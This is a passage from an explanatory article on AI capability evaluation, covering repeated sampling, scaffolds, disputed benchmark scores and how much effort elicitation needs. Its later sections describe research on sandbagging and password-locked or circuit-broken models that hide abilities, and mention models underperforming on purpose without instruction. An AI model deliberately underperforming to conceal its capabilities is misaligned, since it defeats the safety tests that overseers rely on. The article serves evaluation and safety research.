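Verifiers also reject right answers. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 competitive programming problems had known-correct solutions that failed the tests. That usually does less harm, because the model can try again until a right answer passes. Tests that give different results on different runs are more worrying, and 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues had them. If a faulty repair passes by luck one time in 20, 50 attempts give it a 92% chance of passing at least once. Brown and colleagues got similar results when they excluded those issues, so such luck doesn't explain the 56%.

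Better selection methods exist. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using as much compute as 256 separate attempts and a trained scoring model to choose among the answers. The score kept improving past the point where majority voting levelled off. So the plateau that Brown and colleagues found is a limit of the selection methods they tried.

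In half their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether its answers were correct, which is stronger feedback than any ordinary verifier gives. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. A programmer with good tests can realistically provide such feedback, but a researcher whose question has no known answer can't.

### One long attempt or ten short ones?

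Ten attempts usually cost ten times as much as one, so comparing pass@10 with pass@1 mixes the effect of repetition with the effect of spending more. McFadyen and colleagues removed that problem by holding the total number of tokens fixed. They compared one attempt that could use the whole budget with ten that each had a tenth of it, averaged over six models:

| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One long attempt | Any of ten short attempts |
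|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |

Splitting a token budget across ten attempts helps only if a tenth of the budget is enough to make progress on the task. On HealthBench, ten short attempts began to beat one long attempt at a total of about 23,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, this took between 23 and 30 million tokens, presumably because an agent has to read a lot of code before it can fix anything.

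The two largest gains, on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, are also the hardest for a user to obtain, because neither benchmark has a test suite or proof checker that a user could run to find the best of ten answers. The software benchmarks, where users can at least run some tests, gained much less. Even the figures for one long attempt depend partly on the answer key, since any right answer submitted along the way counted. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, "right" meant scoring above the median. A small pilot in the same study suggests that a language model choosing among those submissions can recover much of the difference on some benchmarks.

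On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although this test used only twelve problems. A newer model can often notice a mistake and start again within a single attempt, so it has less need of separate attempts. That would also make older results on repeated sampling a poor guide to how much current models gain from it.

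### Announcements with two scores

Developers sometimes publish a score for a single attempt next to a higher one for several attempts or several agents. The higher scores don't all mean the same thing:

| Model | Benchmark | Single | Parallel | How the parallel score came about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified (489 tasks) | 63.7% | 70.3% | best-of-n with a scoring model |
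| Claude Opus 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 72.5% | 79.4% | best-of-n with a scoring model |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 72.7% | 80.2% | best-of-n with a scoring model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 91.9% | four agents working together |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 74.3% | four agents working together |
| GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 99.2% | pass@4 |

The appendix to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) explains the first row. Anthropic ran several attempts at each task, discarded any repair that broke the tests already visible in the project, ranked the rest with a scoring model, and submitted the top one. Anthropic did not use the hidden tests to choose, so the 70.3% is a real best-of-n score, and a customer with the same software could have expected a similar score.

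Both scores in that row cover the 489 tasks that worked on Anthropic's systems, and on those tasks parallel attempts added 6.6 points. For the official leaderboard, Anthropic counted the other 11 tasks as failures, which lowers the single-attempt score to about 62.3%. Comparing that score with 70.3% would overstate the gain from parallel attempts as 8 points.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* led with the new models' single-attempt scores, and Beebom's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Set a New Benchmark* also reported the higher scores from multiple attempts. *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025), from the technology newsletter Interconnects, called the presentation of the higher scores arguably misleading, because customers had no access to the set-up behind them. But it gave Anthropic credit for using a scoring model instead of reporting pass@10, since users would benefit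 if the method became a product. It suggested that a fair comparison would test each model as customers will use it, test every model at its peak, or group models by the compute they spend on a question. Only the first was practical, because developers don't publish the information the other two require.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced ultra, a setting available on some paid plans that by default coordinates four agents working in parallel on one task. The agents work together and deliver one result, so the formula for pass@k doesn't apply, and nobody needs the answer key to choose the correct attempt. The gains in the table are about 3 points each. Ultra uses more tokens, but OpenAI reports that it also finishes the work sooner.

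Readers can easily confuse the two scores even when both are published. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, OpenAI's results table lists 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.2% for Sol in the ultra setting. The text of the same announcement gives 92.2% as GPT-5.6 Sol's score, without mentioning ultra in that sentence. Two months later, OpenAI reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. That is slightly better than Sol's ordinary score of 90.4%, but a reader who remembered the 92.2% would conclude that the new model was slightly worse at browsing.

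## How much do scaffolds and prompts change a score?

One task in SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix code that fails on negative hours. Fixes in this benchmark are usually short. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that the ones annotators expected to take under 15 minutes change five lines on average. But a model can't change even five lines until a scaffold has given it the bug report and ways to find the right file, edit it and run the result. A poor scaffold can make the model fail at any of these steps, even if the model knows how to fix the bug.

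### One repair from start to finish

The scaffold first sends the model instructions. Epoch AI's prompt contains the bug report, a list of tools and the token budget, and it forbids changes to the tests. Without that rule, a model might rename a function while fixing the bug. Even if the fix was correct, the hidden tests would call the function by its old name and fail.

Next, the model has to find the code that handles hours. An ordinary text search of a large project can return hundreds of lines, which all stay in the record that the model rereads at every later step. *SWE-agent* (2024) introduced a scaffold with tools suited to a language model instead of a human programmer. It has a search tool, a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, and an editor that checks each change for syntax errors. Brand and Denain report that these tools work better than standard shell commands. *From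 Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) credits SWE-agent with showing that carefully designed tools of this kind make agents significantly better at navigating a project, editing code and running tests.

The editor's syntax check matters because without it, a missing bracket goes unnoticed until the tests crash, and the model then has to work out whether its approach or its syntax was wrong. A model also has to call the editor in exactly the right format. When Brand and Denain gave models SWE-agent's tools, some often called them incorrectly and failed the task for that reason alone. Epoch AI's current scaffold offers one editing tool in Anthropic's style and another in OpenAI's, so most models will have one they are used to.

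To check its repair, the model writes a small test with negative hours, runs it, reads any error and tries again. This requires a working copy of the project with the right versions of its libraries, and Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems. The machine's computing resources also affect the score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource limits, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. Success rates rose as the limits loosened, and gu-log's summary of the experiment, *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), reports a gap of up to 6 points.

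All this time the record is growing, and the scaffold sends the whole of it to the model at every step. If each step adds s tokens, then after n steps the model has read

s × n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. With 2,000 tokens per step, 50 steps produce a record of 100,000 tokens, but the model has read about 2.5 million. Epoch AI therefore sets separate limits of 2 million new tokens and 20 million reread ones. A scaffold that counted both against a single limit of 2 million would stop this run after 44 steps. Deleting the oldest messages saves tokens, but it can delete what the model has learned. OpenAI's changes to the ARC-AGI-3 harness, which stopped it from discarding old moves and reasoning, also cut the number of tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote to a sixth.

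Finally, the scaffold has to collect an answer. If a model exceeds its limit on SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI's scaffold submits the code as it stands, so a finished repair counts even if the model was still checking it. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI makes the model answer once it has used 660,000 of its 1,000,000 tokens. A scaffold that stopped at the limit without collecting an answer would record a zero.

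In the negative-hours task, the hidden tests also check negative minutes, which the bug report doesn't mention. A model that fixes only what the bug report describes will fail, no matter how good its scaffold is.

### The same model in different surroundings

With older models, the layout of a question could greatly change the score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, and LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats. Formatting still affected accuracy when they used larger models, more worked examples in the prompt or models trained to follow instructions. The formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same prompt was not necessarily fair.

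Answer format also affected scores. Epoch AI recorded 15% for Yi-34B-Chat on GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%. The model often failed to write its answer in the required format and got no credit.

Leading models have largely outgrown this on simple tests. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for top models with its own and found no significant differences. Agents are another matter, as these comparisons show:

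| Model | Benchmark | What changed | Difference (points) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent or Agentless | 10.2 | Brand and Denain |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI's 2025 scaffold or Agentless | 24.6 | Brand and Denain |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | choice of scaffold | up to 11 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | choice of scaffold | up to 15 | Epoch AI |
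| A MiniMax model | tau-bench (conversations with a simulated customer) | standard interface or MiniMax's own | 23 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | ARC-AGI-3 | Standard or Provider Adapter harness | 80.5 | ARC Prize |

Chance doesn't explain differences this large, because a score near 50% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points. But "up to" refers to the largest gap Epoch AI found, so changing the scaffold would typically matter less. DeepSeek also ran the test that produced its higher score, so other things besides the scaffold may have changed.

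Some of these gains come from extra attempts rather than better tools. Agentless, which OpenAI called the best open-source scaffold of 2024, follows a fixed sequence of locating the fault, drafting several repairs and picking one, rather than letting the model choose its next step. Brand and Denain also cite a rise from 62.3% to 70.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "a custom scaffolding". That appears to be Anthropic's best-of-n result, so it provides little evidence about the effect of better tools.

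Brand and Denain conclude that scaffolds matter as much as models on this benchmark. This claim, like a similar one by Zhang and colleagues, is plausible only for models of similar ability. GPT-4o reached 33.2% with the best open scaffold of 2024, and about six months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly doubled that score with single attempts.

### Converting a scaffold into training compute

Ten points on one benchmark may be harder to gain than twenty on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the scaffold or prompt. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds b points, a scaffold that adds Δ points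 has a compute-equivalent gain of

CEG = 10^(Δ/b)

If b is 10, a scaffold that adds 5 points has the same effect on the score as multiplying training compute by about 3.2, and one that adds 10 points has the same effect as multiplying it by 10.

Davidson and colleagues surveyed published results on tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, methods of choosing among several answers, and methods of generating training data, but ran no experiments of their own. Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. The techniques were also inexpensive to develop, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

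These multipliers are very sensitive to b, because it is in the exponent. If b were 5 instead of 10, a scaffold that adds 10 points would be worth 100 times the training compute instead of 10. The unit also leaves out the cost of running the model, so it can hide the difference in cost between making 100 attempts at every question and using a better prompt. The survey also dates from 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length. A technique that makes a model think step by step would add much less to a model that already does.

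### Why did OpenAI and Epoch AI get different scores for o3?

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when most rivals scored around 2%. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). People offered several explanations for the gap, and more than one could be true.

Compute is one factor. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying the company got over 25% with o3 in "aggressive test-time compute settings". Epoch AI's earlier scaffold stopped a model at 100,000 tokens per problem, which would have ruled out very long attempts.

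The scaffold may also have differed, but OpenAI didn't describe the one it used. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suggests that o3 had roughly the same help as the smaller o3-mini, which OpenAI had tested with a Python tool. o3-mini scored 32% in that test and 11% in Epoch AI's. Since Epoch AI's scaffold also lets models run Python, the tool probably doesn't explain the gap.

The o3 that OpenAI released was also a different model from the one it had shown in December, as the company confirmed to ARC Prize. On ARC-AGI-1, the earlier model had scored 76% at low compute and 88% at high compute, while the released one scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder. "Low" didn't mean the same amount of compute in the two tests, so the lower scores are weaker evidence than they seem that the released model was less capable.

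Epoch AI had also changed the set of problems between the two tests. OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and had access to the statements and solutions of all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on these questions, but outsiders couldn't rule it out from the published score.

The best clue to the cause of the gap is in OpenAI's December announcement, which gave two scores for o3, one above 25% and one no higher than 10%. The lower score was about the same as Epoch AI's later result, even though it came from the earlier model on the earlier problems, run in some other way. Compute and scaffolding therefore probably account for most of the gap, and the new model and new problems for less. Confirming this would require running both models in both set-ups on the same problems, which only OpenAI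 could have arranged.

### Does the gain carry over to new tasks?

A scaffold that raises a benchmark score by 20 points may have made the model better at a whole type of work, or only at that benchmark. A tester can check by running the unchanged scaffold on tasks its designers never saw. Most of the gain remains if the scaffold is general, but it disappears if the scaffold is specific to the benchmark. The result can depend on how new the tasks are, since a scaffold may help with new puzzles of a familiar type but not with anything else.

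The startup Poetiq built a scaffold for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC Prize (2025) classes the scaffold as a refinement loop, in which the model typically proposes many solutions, software checks them against the example pairs, and the model revises them until one fits. On puzzles that Poetiq hadn't seen, the scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to about $31.

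That is 38 times the price, but Poetiq's scaffold must have used the extra computation well. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Google's own high-compute version, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 45% at $77.16. Poetiq got a better score for 40% of that price.

The gain carried over to other models. Poetiq reported a similar improvement on Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task. In December 2025, Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2 for under $8 per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), although it had to adjust the prompt and code first.

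By this test, Poetiq's scaffold is general across ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and across models, but these results don't show that it would help with other work. ARC Prize called the refinement scaffolds it had seen "domain-specific". They might be, because every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle comes with examples that software can use to check a proposed rule, and a legal question or a business plan doesn't.

ARC Prize was stricter about scaffolds for its next benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes two ways to game the score. Someone who knows the particular games can write their solutions into the harness. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Someone who knows only the style of the games can still supply strategies for them, or train a model on many games made to resemble them. To exclude both methods, ARC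 Prize tested every model on its official leaderboard with the same five-sentence prompt and no tools, on games it kept private.

The paper supports this policy with an experiment. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. In a version of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The paper concludes that gains on games the researchers had seen don't carry over to unseen ones. The Decoder also described the 97.1% as a result on a known game.

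The paper's account doesn't quite support that, because neither game is among the three it names as the researchers' targets. Both should therefore have been new to the researchers. If so, the Duke harness carried over almost perfectly to one unfamiliar game and not at all to the other. An average over all the games would be a better measure of the harness's generality than these two extremes.

The experiment showed that Opus 4.6 could read the games and send its moves well enough to nearly master one of them with help. ARC Prize took this as a sign that its test's format wasn't holding models back. But even a test with "no harness" uses software that controls what the model retains, and OpenAI's results with GPT-5.6 Sol four months later showed that the format could hold models back.

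ARC Prize now also allows the Provider Adapter harness. With GPT-6 Astra, this harness easily meets the test of generality, because OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT and its coding agent, and the gain appeared on games that were not public. Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapter at every effort setting.

### Is the scaffold part of the ability?

ARC Prize argues for a minimal harness because its human testers solved the games without any briefing. If a model needs an engineer to write down a strategy first, the score partly measures the engineer's work. On this view, a harness made for one benchmark supplies the model with human knowledge, and counting its contribution would exaggerate how close AI is to general intelligence.

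OpenAI argues for testing models with the settings that its customers use. Testing a model without memory or tools measures a setup that nobody uses outside the benchmark. A company that wants its bugs fixed, or fears an attack on its network, has little reason to care whether the skill comes from the model or from the tools built around it.

Knowing how much human work each new task requires resolves much of the disagreement. A scaffold that an engineer writes once and that then handles thousands of different bugs can reasonably be treated as part of the system. But if every new type of game needs another week of an engineer's time, the system can't do the work by itself, and its price should include that week. ARC Prize makes a similar compromise. Its community leaderboard accepts specially built harnesses, which the foundation considers economically valuable, but it warns against reading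 their scores as progress toward general intelligence.

Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. Testers who tune a scaffold separately for each model to serve both purposes can easily end up tuning it to the benchmark.

The boundary between model and scaffold also changes over time. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique, and OpenAI later trained it into o1. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too.

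### Do newer models need less scaffolding?

Newer models need less help with strategy on ARC-AGI-3. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in ARC Prize's minimal set-up, at 0.5%. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that the record was still 1.5% at the end of June. Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder, and Astra raised it to 62.7% in September.

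Astra can also build some of its own scaffolding. ARC Prize tested it in a more elaborate harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra wrote programs to read the board, model the rules and search for a plan. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat and another to predict patrols. A few months earlier, designers had built procedures like these into their harnesses by hand.

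Software repair benchmarks have also moved toward simpler scaffolds. The SWE-bench developers now compare models in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop with a command line and no special tools. Epoch AI's current scaffold adds little more than the two editing tools and no longer has SWE-agent's file viewer or search command. Epoch AI finds that scaffolds make the most difference for weaker models.

Yet Astra's best score rose by 37 points with the Provider Adapter. The adapter only manages the model's memory to match how OpenAI's models were trained, and contains no advice about how to win a game. MiniMax's 23-point gain also came from a change of interface, not from better instructions.

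Newer models need less advice, but they can still do badly in a scaffold that doesn't match their training. OpenAI reports that it traced surprisingly low scores on ARC-AGI-3 and at least one earlier public benchmark to generic harnesses that dropped the model's reasoning. Giving every model the same simple harness treats them equally only if none of them depends on something the harness discards.

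## How hard must evaluators try before a low score means anything?

A model that breaks into a test server without help has shown that it can, however little effort the tester made, provided the answer hadn't leaked and the grader worked. A failure is more ambiguous. The model may lack the skill, or the tester may have given it too few tokens or used a harness that threw away its reasoning, as one ARC-AGI-3 harness did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

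Failing a test is better evidence that a model lacks an ability when the tester was thorough, but the score alone doesn't show how thorough the tester was. Suppose a government tests 200 models, half of which could carry out a serious cyberattack. A careless tester misses the ability in 60 of the 100 dangerous models. Those 60 fail along with the 100 models that lack the ability, so 37.5% of the models that fail are dangerous. A careful tester misses only 5, so 105 models fail and fewer than 5% of those are dangerous.

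### The elicitation gap

Write S(e₀) for the score a tester measured, where e₀ stands for everything the tester chose, including the budget, tools, prompt and any extra training. The elicitation gap is the difference between that score and the best one that feasible choices would have produced:

gap = max S(e) − S(e₀)

The maximum covers every feasible set-up e. The tester's own set-up is one of these, so the gap can't be negative, and S(e₀) is a lower bound on what the model can do. (On a small test, luck can still push a measured score above the model's true average.)

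Small budgets, faulty tools and refusals can all make a model score below its ability. A model that declines dangerous requests will do badly on a test of dangerous skills, but a criminal may find a way around the refusals. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for AI companies, therefore recommends giving outside testers at least a "helpful-only" version of the model, one not trained to refuse. A poor prompt can also lower the score, for instance if it lets the model assume that a human will do part of the task.

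Many testers only prompt a model, but somebody who stole its weights, the numbers that training produces, could also fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the task. Part of the gap between a model's test score and what it can later do comes from techniques invented after the test. The techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improve models without expensive retraining, so a model can become more capable after passing a safety test.

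A prompt used for elicitation shouldn't supply the ability under test. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating French words into English, where a prompt can reasonably tell the model to act as a professional translator but can't include a French-English dictionary. The paper defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that nobody has tried might still bring it out.

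### Sorting failures by their cause

Guidelines from METR (2024) describe a practical way to narrow the gap. The tester can change almost anything while working on a set of development tasks, but keeps a separate set of test tasks for the final score. METR asks for the best available scaffold and at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions and using tools. The tester then reads the transcripts of failed runs, fixes what went wrong and tries again. Because this tuning doesn't use the test tasks, it can't inflate the final score by fitting the scaffold to them. If the model does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the tester has probably overfitted, and METR suggests also trying a less finely tuned agent.

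Some failures also appear on the test tasks, and what the tester should do about them depends on the cause:

| Type of failure | Example | What to do on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | a bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | fix it and rerun, correct the mistake and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | record a failure, after an honest attempt to fix such problems on the development tasks |
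| Tradeoff | the model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development tasks and record whatever failures remain |

A failure is spurious if a small fix would remove it on nearly every kind of task. METR's test is whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct the mistake. Failures that involve tradeoffs are harder to fix because the obvious correction may hurt performance on other tasks. For example, telling a model to check its work less would save tokens on one task but let errors through on another.

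A tester could keep tuning indefinitely, so METR gives a stopping rule. The tester must address every spurious failure on the development tasks. For other failures, the tester can stop after addressing all the major types, or after addressing the five most important and finding that new types keep appearing.

The token budget should be high enough that a larger one would hardly raise the score. In a companion experiment, METR (2024) allowed 500,000 tokens per task, intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need, and confirmed that scores had levelled off within that budget. That number is out of date, since the agents in AISI's cybersecurity tests were still improving at 50 million tokens, but evaluators can check whether scores have levelled off at any budget.

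METR also recommends looking at how a model's success rate varies with task difficulty. A model should solve nearly all of the easiest tasks and almost none of the hardest. If it often fails on easy ones, poor elicitation is probably the cause.

A developer who wants to avoid costly precautions has a reason to prefer a low score, and several of METR's rules guard against this. Decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat must not lower the total. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts of all the failed runs and check that the testers were entitled to leave each failure unfixed. The testers also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the score to check this declaration.

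These rules are sensible, but METR had not yet run a full evaluation with them and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Sorting the failures also takes judgment. METR classes a failure as spurious when the model gives up with plenty of tokens left, but as a tradeoff when it abandons one approach too easily. I doubt that two reviewers would always agree on which had happened.

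Evaluators can also run out of time. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 later in 2024, it could not clear up the spurious failures in ten days. Small changes to the scaffold were still bringing large gains, so METR couldn't confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do.

### How large should the safety margin be?

Even a thorough tester can't try techniques that don't exist yet, so METR recommends adding a safety margin to the measured score. If T is the score at which a developer would need extra precautions, and m is the margin, the result is reassuring only if

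S(e₀) + m < T

METR ran a companion experiment to estimate m. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as fixing a faulty server or finding facts on the web. Before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and use tools, the model solved about 5% of the tasks in a simple scaffold. OpenAI's June 2023 version solved about 30% in the same scaffold, a gain that METR puts at 26 points before rounding. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a reward model that chose the best of eight actions at every step. These additions raised the score to 38%, but the 8-point gain was within the noise.

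The choice between these two figures could decide the outcome of a safety test. If the threshold is 50% and a model scores 38%, adding a margin of 8 points gives 46%, which is still below the threshold, but adding 26 points gives 64%, which is above it.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve an agent dramatically once a developer has trained it well. The 26-point figure may be inflated because the researchers spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. They could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, so someone with access to the weights might have gained more than 8 points. A margin measured on one set of tasks is also a poor guide to the margin needed on another. The experiment predates models that reason at length, and in 2026 a change of harness alone added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3.

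### Experiments with a known hidden ability

With an ordinary model, nobody knows the maximum in the formula for the gap or, therefore, how much of the gap an elicitation method has closed. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by building models whose hidden ability they knew. They trained a model to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming, for instance, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated the poor answers of Pythia-1B. The researchers then tried to recover the good answers without the password and compared the results with the model's score with the password.

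Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a whole program. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and fine-tuning could unlock abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password.

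The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, as demonstrations, the locked model did better than Llama but often stayed far below its real ability, no matter how many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluations of Claude 3 for dangerous skills, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

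They also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write a good demonstration but a grader can recognize a good answer. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, trained on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. That recovered most of the hidden skill at programming and at explaining errors in code. It did worse on mathematics, where the model, imitating Pythia-1B, rarely produced a right answer for training to reinforce.

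This is a serious limitation for safety testing. Evaluators worry most about abilities in which a model surpasses human experts, and experts can't write adequate demonstrations of those abilities. If the model's visible attempts are also nearly all bad, reinforcement learning has few good attempts to reinforce.

A password is also an artificial way to hide an ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models with the password lock from the start, instead of adding it afterwards, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. An ability hidden in a real model might be even harder to unlock. The experiments also leave out tools and scaffolds, which can extend what a model can do.

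Later work shows how much the best method varies from model to model. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested several methods on models from an earlier study, *The elicitation game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025). Some of these have a password lock. Others are "circuit-broken", which means that training disrupts the model's internal processing of the protected questions. Each type comes in a base version and an "instruct" version, which has had training in following instructions. These are the scores, in percent:

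| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training a few selected components | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

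A tester who relied on worked examples would have done well with the locked models but badly with the circuit-broken base model, where fine-tuning scored more than twice as high. Fine-tuning did badly on the locked models. This seems to conflict with Greenblatt and colleagues' results, but they also found fine-tuning inefficient with few demonstrations on multiple-choice questions, the conditions Niyigaba and colleagues used.

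Niyigaba and colleagues developed the method in the last row. It compares a model's internal activity when the model answers honestly and when it underperforms, finds the attention heads (small components that pass information between words) whose links to related heads weaken most, and trains only those. The researchers also ran the rival methods themselves, so independent tests of the new one would be useful.

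A separate experiment used prompts that told ordinary models to answer badly. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, and other researchers have seen models do it in controlled settings without being explicitly told to. Five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 27% to 73%, but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Fine-tuning brought Mistral-24B's accuracy to 68%. A tester who doesn't know how a model hides an ability should therefore try several methods and keep the highest score.

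### What do the rules require?

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the most explicit requirement for elicitation. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" that minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Examples include adapting test-time compute, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

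Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's power to demand information, gain access to models or order recalls was due to start on August 2, 2026. The "state of the art" standard has the advantage of rising as techniques improve, but it doesn't specify how many tokens or weeks a tester should spend.

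Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and for a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these numbers with a requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries" and to estimate informally how later improvements would affect the results. It explained that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer. It also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-n and step-by-step prompting, though it considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low.

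Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, mentions elicitation only in the record of past changes. Anthropic instead promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk and to publish its evidence and reasoning in regular Risk Reports, some of which outside experts will review. The old 1% rule was arbitrary, and a company could have met it with badly designed tests, but an outsider could have checked whether the company met it. Under the new policy, reviewers need the Risk Reports to describe the elicitation in enough detail for them to judge it.

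OpenAI's rules treat success and failure on an evaluation differently. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company as regarding "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound. A low score therefore can't show by itself that a model lacks a capability, though this doesn't specify how hard evaluators must try.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on September 1 that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI had waited for a clear success, the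 warning would have come 25 days later.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by mid-August. Greenblatt and colleagues cited Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, among the company plans that included fine-tuning in dangerous-capability tests.

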